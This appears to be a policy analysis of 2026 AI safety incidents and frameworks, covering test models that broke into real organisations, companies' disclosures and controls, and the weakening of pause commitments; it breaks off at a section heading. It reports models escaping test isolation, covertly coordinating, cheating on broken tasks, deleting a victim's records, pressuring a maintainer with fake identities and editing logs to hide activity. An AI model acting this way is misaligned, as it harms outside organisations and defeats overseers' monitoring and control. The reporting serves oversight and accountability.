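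Openness has also let outsiders check models. In October 2026 the Canadian developer Cohere reported that a Qwen3.8 model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test (Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*). Cohere competes with Alibaba, so its report needs independent confirmation, but other testers can download a Qwen3.8 model and try to reproduce the result. They can't fix the copies already in use, so scrutiny after release does more to improve the next model than to limit harm from the current one.

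Open weights spread power only to a limited extent. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, which take up about 750 gigabytes of memory at one byte each, far more than a home computer has. Companies, universities, governments and well-funded criminals can run a model that large, but everyone else depends on a hosted service. A developer can also stop sharing its best models at any time, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max.

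Opponents also argue that costly rules protect the leading companies. An expert quoted in Ma's article accuses rivals of using a "security" narrative to push for technological blockades and cement a dominant position. The suspicion has some basis. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned about open-weight models with advanced cyber skills three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a competing product. His commercial interest is a reason to check the warning against independent tests, which give it some support. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found GLM-5.2 about as capable on narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model only four months older.

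A small developer could hardly afford to match OpenAI, which spends a fifth as much on monitoring as on the work itself, or to host six embedded evaluators. But any company that can train a frontier model can afford a committee and a set of tests, which is most of what DeepSeek has promised. California already reserves its heavier duties for large developers, but a small company can also release a very dangerous model, so it would make more sense to tie the duties to what a model can do.

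Governments could also pay for testing. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 at no charge to Z.ai's customers or rivals, but it finished on 8 July, 22 days after the weights came out. Z.ai's two-week delay for GLM-5.3 would have been about a week too short for a review of that length. A Chinese developer might not want to give an unreleased model to an American agency, and Beijing might not allow it, but a Chinese institute such as Shanghai AI Laboratory could do the same work.

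## How four companies responded when test models entered outside systems

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each learned that models had broken into the systems of real organisations during hacking exercises meant to measure how dangerous the models were. The failures were so similar that they allow a rare comparison of the companies' internal controls.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

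OpenAI had at least three chances to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw AI agents reaching the internet without permission and leaving messages for one another, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to a hacking test but advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders investigating a failed internal service found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day, and between 11 and 13 July they got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

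Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It announced the breach on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert, this time about agents attacking the company's own research systems. Staff connected the two cases on 20 July and told Hugging Face. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on 21 July.

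OpenAI's one-day response was quick, but it had little to gain by waiting. Hugging Face had already announced the breach, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence. The technical report of 26 August is stronger evidence of OpenAI's honesty, because it disclosed warnings from May and June that outsiders could hardly have discovered. OpenAI (2026) did not mention those warnings in its first announcement and credited its security team with discovering the activity internally, but the investigation was then only two days old.

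The worst failure was that the leaders who dealt with the July outage hadn't been told how extensively the agents had been communicating. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also acknowledges that the monitors that read models' written reasoning did not cover these tests. By OpenAI's estimate, its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but staff improved the monitoring using what they learned from this incident, so it might still miss a different kind of misbehaviour.

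OpenAI attributes the models' conduct to cheating, persistence on impossible tasks, unauthorised communication and a willingness to adopt other agents' goals. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI now trains its models to stop or report the problem when a task is broken.

OpenAI halted the hacking test soon after the alert of 19 July, but it did not end all training and use of the main model until 25 July. Another version from the same family was still running on 29 July. The company also paused some training of other models and has since drawn up clearer rules on who can stop a run.

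### One testing company, three developers

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It began the review on 23 July, when it also stopped all its cyber evaluations, and by the next day it had found three incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says all three involved exercises from Irregular, an outside testing company. Anthropic had told its models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the connection open.

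In the most serious case, a model gained access to several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. On 27 July, Anthropic notified Irregular and two of the three affected organisations, neither of which had noticed anything. It could not initially reach the third. The public learned of the incidents on 30 July.

Irregular had also tested models for Meta and Google. In *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, Sabin (2026) reports that Irregular's spokesperson said all relevant developers were notified in late July. Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew of the open connection until Anthropic's review. Meta and Google therefore probably learned of their incidents because of that review. Google's incident happened in May, which suggests that nobody at Google noticed it for about two months.

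Meta confirmed on 5 August that its Muse Spark model had broken into another company. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), it blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". A source told CNN (2026) that some test environments deliberately allow limited internet access and that a rare setup problem had occurred. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called Meta's statement very brief and vague. Meta promised Fortune (2026) a full retrospective. It may have confirmed the break-in only because a reporter had the story, since The Information's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* ran as an exclusive.

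Google said nothing publicly until 18 September, when it confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that Gemini had entered three companies' systems. It had not thought public disclosure was required, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Google had made sure the three companies knew, and it says they suffered no damage, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Telling those companies was the most urgent duty, but other developers also needed to know that such tests could go wrong, and Google left it to Anthropic and Meta to warn them.

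The entries for Meta in this table reflect its August statement.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed | Hugging Face detected the breach; OpenAI later identified its models as the cause | Anthropic, in a review prompted by OpenAI's case | Undisclosed; probably Irregular | Apparently Irregular, which notified developers in late July |
| Time from discovery to public disclosure | One day | Six days for three incidents; a fourth, found in August, became public on 9 September | Undisclosed; probably about a week | About seven weeks |
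| Who was told | Hugging Face, other affected services and the board's safety committee | Irregular and the affected organisations | Undisclosed | The three affected companies |
| What the company said went wrong | Misaligned models, weak monitoring of tests and slow escalation | At first mainly a faulty test setup; later also misaligned models | Irregular's misconfiguration | The model mistook real companies for test targets; not misalignment |
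| Work stopped | The hacking test, all work with the main model and some other training | All cyber evaluations, then higher-risk training for several weeks | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| What changed | Stronger isolation, monitoring of tests and clearer authority to stop them | Stronger isolation, automatic blocking and rules for outside testers | Undisclosed | Irregular's procedures; any changes at Google undisclosed |

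Anthropic, Meta and Google used the same testing company, Irregular, and probably heard about the problem within days of one another, so the difference between six days and seven weeks mostly reflects their own choices. Meta blamed Irregular, but the developers also played a part. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and Anthropic accepted that either side could have checked the connection before starting.

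Anthropic's changes do the most to prevent a repeat of this mistake. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a monitor that blocks suspicious actions, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now check that the environment is sealed and that the task has a solution, and must give the model explicit limits. Anthropic also acknowledges that its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

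### Faulty tests or misaligned models

Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It said the models attacked real systems because they believed everything they encountered was part of a simulation. In September Anthropic largely withdrew that explanation, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs.

Researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in its run and edited what it saw. Clearer evidence that the environment was real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had recklessly pursued the task despite possible harm. The September account also revealed that Opus 4.7 had deleted records belonging to the company it attacked,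 which the July post had not mentioned.

Google's claim that Gemini was not misaligned needs the same kind of test. Google says the model stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies. One of Anthropic's research models also stopped, but it continued the attack in most reruns, so Anthropic thinks the good outcome may have been luck. Google may be right about Gemini, but three runs in which the model stopped after it had already gained access are not enough to show that.

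Anthropic found no single root cause but suspects that training tasks that reward cheating contributed. To investigate, it trained a model on 80 flawed tasks. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems, while Anthropic's ordinary models did not behave as badly. The company had been trying to remove flawed tasks for months. In April, before anyone at Anthropic knew of the break-ins, it froze changes to its main training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Human reviewers still let some flawed tasks through by dismissing correct warnings.

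In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, which is still often enough that they need containment.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5

A separate incident took place at AISI, the British government body that tests frontier models. AISI had given the models internet access and turned off the developers' cyber filters to measure what a capable attacker might achieve. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of 122 runs took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

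In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The institute notified GitHub, which hosted the project, and published its report on 4 August. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable. It now requires a specific justification for such access and is adding monitoring that can block actions during a test.

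Anthropic had stopped its own cyber evaluations on 23 July, two days before the first of these actions, but it has not said whether it warned AISI at the time. A warning might have helped, although OpenAI's 21 July announcement had already given every tester a reason to check its own arrangements.

Anthropic initially called for a broader conversation about safe evaluation and promised an investigation (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). It published the results on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs. The company judged the behaviour severe, and Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) describes it as overreach and dishonesty.

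AISI published its own investigation the same day. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often attacked in simulations, even where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar results, but the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

The British case also weakens Anthropic's reassurance in September that it had found no attempt to conceal evidence in the four incidents from its own tests. During AISI's test, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it.

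### Why release rules did not apply

The companies' safety frameworks mainly set out what must happen before a model reaches customers, but these models were in testing or internal use. OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, so no release decision would have caught the problem. Google requires its full assessment only before a first external release, OpenAI's safeguards during development apply only at its Critical capability level, and Anthropic has no cyber threshold.

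The frameworks helped create the danger. Testing a model against a threshold means measuring the most it can do, so staff switch off the filters that customers' versions have. OpenAI later found that its normal ChatGPT setup and instructions could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. Anthropic found that the filters on Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. Both results suggest that the release safeguards missing from the tests work against this behaviour.

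The usual remedy is to isolate the test. The isolation then has to be at least as reliable as the safeguards it replaces, but developers had treated it as routine engineering. A safety framework could require staff to check the isolation before each dangerous test and to stop the test if they detect unexpected internet access. OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted similar rules in their research operations. These rules would be harder to abandon under pressure if the companies wrote them into the frameworks that state law makes enforceable.

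California's incident reporting rules would probably not have covered most of these cases either. SB 53 mainly defines a critical safety incident by death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. The definition also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's case comes closest to this. Google's view that it had no duty to tell the public may therefore have been legally correct, at least in California.

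### The European Commission's inquiries

By mid-October the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

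The companies' main defence may be the research exemption in the EU's AI Act, which some lawyers argue covers tests like these. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A developer could argue that it meant to run a simulation and never chose to test in the real world. The Commission could answer that the break-ins affected real companies, whatever the developer intended.

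The exemption looks strongest for OpenAI's internal research model, which was never going on the market, and weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the same break-in and seems to have been on sale by then. The Commission also faces a timing problem, because the known break-ins happened before its enforcement powers began in August 2026.

A broad exemption makes sense for experiments that affect nobody outside the laboratory. If it also covered these incidents, the Commission could regulate a model's release but not the tests in which the model first attacked someone. But a very narrow exemption might lead companies to run fewer realistic tests and learn less about their models before selling them.

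The press reports name only OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that have published the most about their incidents. If Google and Meta avoid investigation because they said less, other companies will learn to disclose less. The Commission could prevent this by asking all four companies the same questions.

### Worse control or better honesty

A company may disclose many incidents because it controls its models badly, or because it searches thoroughly and reports what it finds. Anthropic's first review, for example, missed an incident from January, which staff discovered in August while preparing records for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Google has not said how many of Gemini's runs anyone checked, so its three incidents cannot be compared with Anthropic's four.

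In Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, analysts asked whether the July announcement was partly marketing, since a break-in advertises a model's skill. The announcement did compare Anthropic's conduct favourably with OpenAI's. But marketing doesn't explain why Anthropic later withdrew the more flattering explanation and published evidence that Mythos 5 was the worst of the models it tested.

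Honesty about incidents and control over test models need separate evidence. Anthropic showed honesty by reporting break-ins that two of the victims had not noticed, but its report also showed poor control, because the earliest break-in had gone undetected for months. Of the four companies' accounts, OpenAI's shows the weakest control, because its staff restarted the tests after agents had taken over an internal service. If OpenAI had published only its July announcement, its controls would have looked better. Google and Meta have published too little for outsiders to judge their controls.

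The most useful figure would be the share of runs in which a model attacked a real target after finding an open connection. Irregular may be able to supply it, since it ran exercises with the same fault for several developers. In AISI's exercises, which allow a similar comparison, Mythos 5 acted outside its limits in nine of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. Those samples are small, and the runs were not fully independent because some agents reused material that others had left behind. The figures also compare the models rather than the companies' controls. Controls could be compared by how long it took someone to stop a model after it left its limits, which was about eight weeks at OpenAI, counting from late May, and up to three days at AISI.

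Outside investigators can check whether a company has searched honestly. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI, examined the behaviour of OpenAI's models and published their own report. Anthropic has agreed to give METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and to let its employees share confidential information with the group. If METR finds no further serious cases, Anthropic's count will be much more credible. Neither Google nor Meta has announced a similar investigation.

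Mandatory reporting would make the companies easier to compare. In August the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter about Meta's incident that called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations. If every developer had to search its records the same way and report by the same deadline, a higher incident count would be much better evidence of weak control, because the more candid companies would no longer be the only ones reporting.

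## How promises to pause became conditional on competitors

After the break-ins of July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped tests and training runs that their safety frameworks did not require them to stop. From September 2023, Anthropic's framework had required it to stop training a model if its safeguards fell behind the model's capabilities, almost regardless of what other developers did. Since February 2026, Anthropic has promised to delay a model only in certain competitive situations. OpenAI added a competitor clause to its framework in April 2025. Google also considers other companies' models when it judges a risk, and Meta does so less directly.

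### Anthropic's promise in 2023

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for a model's level of danger. Scaling means making models more capable through more computing power or better methods. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, reads the commitment as a promise to pause both development and deployment. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written to support a British government proposal, calls it perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

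Anthropic also said it would test a model for warning signs at every fourfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that also counts better methods, and at least every three months. It aimed to design tests that would give a warning while the model was still about a factor of six short of the dangerous level. If a test gave a warning and the safeguards weren't ready, training would stop while staff checked whether the test was too sensitive. If the danger was real, training could restart only after Anthropic had defined the next safety level and protected the model's weights to that standard.

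Anthropic expected the promise to cost money, and committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause. It also expected competition, and in a footnote it refused to treat the danger from other companies' language models as an excuse for its own, since that could start a "race to the bottom". It made an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, it would consult governments first and explain its reasons publicly as far as it could.

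By May 2025 the exception was much wider. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer posed a serious risk to the world by passing, or being about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protection. It reasoned that its own model would then add little to the danger. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate. The changelog lists no such addition for versions 2.1 or 2.2, so the footnote probably dates from the October 2024 rewrite. Anthropic had made its promise partly conditional well before version 3, although the main text still required a pause.

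### What version 3 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) made not pausing the default. Anthropic recommends safety measures for the whole industry but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to delay a model in only two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress.

- Anthropic is clearly ahead. If it has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it loses its lead.
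- Every competitor is careful. If strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own measures are at least as good as theirs.

If a competitor introduces a much better safeguard at a similar cost, Anthropic will try hard to match it but will not necessarily delay anything.

Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. In April 2026, after questions from readers, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, contains the firmer statement that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. Any company is free to pause, so this expresses an intention without creating a duty.

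### The same case under each framework

Suppose a company tests a half-trained model and finds that it can do nearly all the work of the company's own AI researchers. The company needs another four months to protect the model's weights properly. Two competitors expect to have similar models in six weeks. One has strong safeguards, and the other has hardly any.

Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, training stops for at least four months, regardless of the careless competitor. Under version 2.2, training still stops, but Anthropic could lower its requirements and restart once the competitor is about to pass the threshold, perhaps within weeks. Version 3.4 requires no pause, because Anthropic isn't clearly ahead and one competitor is careless.

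If the careless competitor dropped out, version 3.4 would require Anthropic to hold its model back until its safeguards matched the careful competitor's. If both competitors dropped out, Anthropic would have to wait until it could show that the risk was contained. Anthropic therefore has to delay only when competitive pressure is low. A delay harms Anthropic least then, but it also does the most good, because no careless competitor can use the time to overtake.

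OpenAI would probably rate the model Critical for AI self-improvement, so it would need adequate safeguards before continuing development. Under its competitor clause, OpenAI can "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" if another developer has a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm this, so it couldn't act on a forecast and would have to wait about six weeks for the careless competitor's model to exist. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's public summary, says the clause applies when a competitor releases such a system, but the framework itself also covers systems that have been developed but not released.

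OpenAI must then meet three conditions. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly, and its safeguards must remain better than the other developer's, with information to support that claim. The last condition is easy to meet if the other developer has hardly any safeguards. The condition on overall risk is stricter, but OpenAI itself assesses whether the risk has increased.

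A competitor's carelessness could also influence a release without OpenAI ever using the clause. Under the framework, whenever OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' released models already create. OpenAI gives no public notice of that judgement.

The 2025 revision also loosened other parts of the framework. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had earlier said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk, and also reported criticism of the competitor clause. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, concludes that the new framework "isn't much of a commitment", partly because of how it treats the level of assurance required of safeguards. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

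At Google, the unnamed governance function would have to approve any release of the model and any high-risk internal use. Google makes an allowance for dangerous models when competitors already offer them. This allowance concerns misuse, but it could make a release easier to approve once the careless competitor's model was on sale.

Meta's framework does not list automated research as a risk, so it would apply to a model that can automate research only if the model also raised concerns about hacking, weapons or loss of control. Meta could then rate the model "critical" because it would uniquely enable a threat. If a competitor released an equally dangerous model, Meta's would arguably no longer be unique, and Meta could lower the rating. The other ground for a "critical" rating does not depend on competitors.

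The companies also differ in what they must publish, and whose agreement they need, if they rely on a competitor's conduct.

| Framework | Public statement | Whose agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Its reasons, as far as possible, and only in an extreme emergency | The board, after consulting governments and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | An acknowledgement of the overall risk from AI | The board, after consulting the Trust |
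| Anthropic, version 3 | An analysis of competitors' models and safeguards, and of the benefits of going ahead | The board and the Trust, if the comparison plays a major role |
| OpenAI, 2025 | An acknowledgement, with information showing that its safeguards are still better | OpenAI's leadership |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | None known | The governance function |
| Meta, 2026 | None known | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |

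The Trust is separate from Anthropic's board, and the company consults it on changes to the policy. Its approval is the strongest check in the table, and no other company has to ask anyone beyond its own managers and directors. But Anthropic has to publish the comparison only if it considers the risk from the whole industry's AI systems high and relies partly on competitors to justify going ahead. If it rates the risk low, as it did in August 2026, it can go ahead without the comparison.

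No company is known to have invoked a competitor clause. OpenAI's silence is fairly good evidence that it hasn't, because it would have had to announce the change, but silence from Google or Meta is very weak evidence. Anthropic no longer needs to invoke one, because version 3 contains no general duty to pause. In both February and July 2026, it wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while less careful ones continue, had "not yet arisen".

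### Anthropic's reasons and what it added

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. It says that if a careful company stops alone, the companies with the weakest protection set the pace, and the careful company loses the ability to do safety research on the best models. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

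This is a serious argument, but it justifies less than Anthropic concluded from it. In the invented case, the company could pause for six weeks before either competitor caught up. It would give up the profit from being first and the use of its own model for safety research, but it would not yet have fallen behind a careless competitor. The argument therefore supports ending a pause once a careless competitor catches up, but not refusing to start one. Version 3's promise for a company in the lead doesn't cover those six weeks, because it applies only if no competitor will soon have a similar model.

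In the post that introduced version 3, Anthropic (2026) also argued that it could not provide some safeguards alone. RAND describes its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community. Government action on AI safety had been slow, so a pause until such protection existed might have had no foreseeable end. However, when Anthropic announced the policy in 2023, it already warned that the requirements for more dangerous models might depend on unsolved research. It made the promise anyway, apparently hoping that governments would act in time.

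Anthropic had also found its thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models also exist by the time such studies finish. These problems are good reasons to rewrite the thresholds, but they have little to do with competitors.

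Anthropic could have kept the promise in name by defining the undeveloped higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Instead, it took the more honest course of admitting that it would no longer make the promise, and did so before it had to choose between pausing and breaking it.

In return, Anthropic committed to publishing much more. Besides the regular Risk Reports, it now keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals on which it grades its own progress. The goals are not binding but are specific enough to check. One was to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing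 an automated system with bounties run between April and September.

Version 3 also requires outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request a review in other cases, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. These additions make it harder for Anthropic to hide a danger, as METR's reviews have shown. But reviewers can only publish their disagreement, whereas the old policy would have required Anthropic to stop the training run.

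### The case against conditional promises

Critics reply that a promise to pause matters most when it is hard to keep. They argue that any company will pause when it has a comfortable lead, so a promise limited to that situation changes little. Semafor reports that an Anthropic board member described the old policy as "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Odysseus asked his crew to tie him to the mast because he expected to be tempted later, and a company has the same reason to commit to pausing before a launch is at stake.

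Mowshowitz reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises from any AI company worthless. He asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't. Strictly speaking, Anthropic changed the policy rather than broke it. The 2023 text allowed Anthropic to amend the policy with the board's approval after consulting the Trust, and as far as is known, no pause was due when version 3 replaced it. But a promise does not really bind a company that can withdraw it before it falls due.

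Conditional promises also allow every company to wait for the others. Suppose three developers each promise to match their competitors' safeguards, provided all of those competitors are careful. If all three start out careless, each can stay careless without breaking its promise, so some company has to improve before it is obliged to. Once all three are careful, the promises require them to stay careful. Conditional promises also depend on evidence about competitors that companies rarely publish. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether its conditions apply.

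Dario Amodei's account of how good practice spreads gives the critics another argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that recruits often join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then take an interest in the practice. If practices spread this way, an unconditional promise to pause set a useful example for competitors, who may also have learned from its removal.

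On 10 February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Version 3 of its policy took effect two weeks later, the same day staff began using Mythos Preview internally. A rewrite of that size probably took much longer than two weeks. It is also unclear whether the old policy would have stopped work on Mythos Preview, since Anthropic already had its third level of safeguards in place and had left the fourth largely undefined. Dated drafts of version 3 would show whether early results from the model influenced the rewrite.

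Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. They said this "moving goalpost" had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and urged Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse course. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the review panel includes several prominent researchers and advocates who share the institute's concerns about advanced AI.

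Anthropic's texts support the reviewers' finding about Anthropic. But "across the board" overstates the change in the industry, because several companies that had promised little have since promised more, including xAI and Nvidia in 2025 and DeepSeek in December 2026. The leading companies have meanwhile weakened their promises, so the frameworks are becoming more alike. The leaders' retreat matters more for safety because they usually have the most dangerous models.

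### Delays without a binding promise

Leading developers continued to delay models after weakening their promises to pause, so a binding promise is not the only thing that can make a company stop. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 under a framework that set no pass mark for honesty. On 30 November, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next frontier model to address security (Johnson, 2026). Amodei describes Anthropic's measures that month as voluntary, and on 2 December Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of its policy as current.

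The old promise, by contrast, is not known to have caused a pause. But Anthropic says the need to comply pushed it to develop the better filters it activated in May 2025 to block help with chemical and biological weapons. A promise of this kind works best if the company finishes its safeguards in time and never has to stop, so counting pauses underestimates its effect.

The autumn delays do not settle the argument in Anthropic's favour either. They lasted weeks rather than months, and no careless competitor was known to be about to take the lead. OpenAI already had a leading model on sale when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its delay. A delay that investors disliked and that let a less careful company overtake would be a harder test.

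A voluntary delay also has no agreed end. Under the 2023 policy, training could restart once specific safeguards were in place, and outsiders could have asked whether they were. Now Anthropic will decide in January whether it is satisfied with its progress, and nobody outside can accuse it of breaking a rule if it goes ahead too soon. Amodei writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "infeasible and undesirable", but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That promise depends on the company's own beliefs, so it is even harder to check than one that depends on its competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

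Developers could answer much of Anthropic's objection to pausing alone by promising unconditionally to pause for a limited time. For example, a company could promise to pause for up to six weeks whenever a model crossed a threshold before its safeguards were ready, and to publish its reasons if it then restarted without them. That would rarely be long enough for a distant competitor to catch up. The company would also need to consider where to make the promise. California can fine a large developer that breaks the framework it publishes under SB 53, but Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate compliance document, so a promise made only in the Responsible Scaling Policy might not be enforceable by any state.

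## Competitive pressure and the 2026 proposals to slow down together

A company that pauses alone, even for six weeks, gives its competitors that time to catch up or pull ahead. Between July and December 2026, staff and executives at the leading American developers proposed ways to slow down together, so that a cautious company would not fall behind. They have made some progress on outside checks and on sharing data, but not on limiting the pace of AI development.

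### Where the pressure comes from

Customers move quickly to a better model. Within eight days of starting to release GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because heavy use had strained its computing capacity (Siddiqui (2026), *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). In 2025 OpenAI could have waited another year for a larger GPT-5, but it was under "intense market pressure" to release something better, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* A developer can also lose sales because its safeguards are strict. In October 2026 Amodei said that rivals sometimes use the strictness of his company's biological safeguards as a selling point against it (Constantin (2026), *I take responsibility*).

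Investors are a newer source of pressure. Amodei announced a delay to Anthropic's next model on 30 November, less than two weeks after the company's shares began trading, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). xAI's parent company, SpaceX, had gone public in June. Shareholders can respond to a delay by selling their shares within hours, though Anthropic's shares rose this time.

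Recruitment gives companies reasons both to move fast and to be cautious. Researchers who want to work on the best models have a reason to join whichever company is ahead, but Amodei says many of Anthropic's recruits chose it for its responsible practices.

Government customers may not favour caution either. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, Anthropic was one of the first frontier developers to move deeply into American defence work, and it used its limits on military use to build a reputation for responsibility. Such limits can antagonise the customer. One website classed the Commerce Department's June order against Fable 5 as retaliation for those limits, though there is too little published evidence to show that.

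Executives also cite China as a reason not to stop. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class model in February, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. According to Constantin, Anthropic later said that GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, although newer Mythos-class models had done much better on one benchmark of that skill.

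The best-documented cases of rushed testing come from OpenAI. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that the company had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date in May, one day before Google's annual developer conference. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers now had days instead of the months they once had, and linked the change to competition. OpenAI denied cutting corners on GPT-4o and said that automation had made later tests faster. Neither report proves that a specific launch by a rival shortened a specific test. To establish that, outsiders would need OpenAI's test schedules from before and after it learned of the rival's plans.

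### A race between two companies

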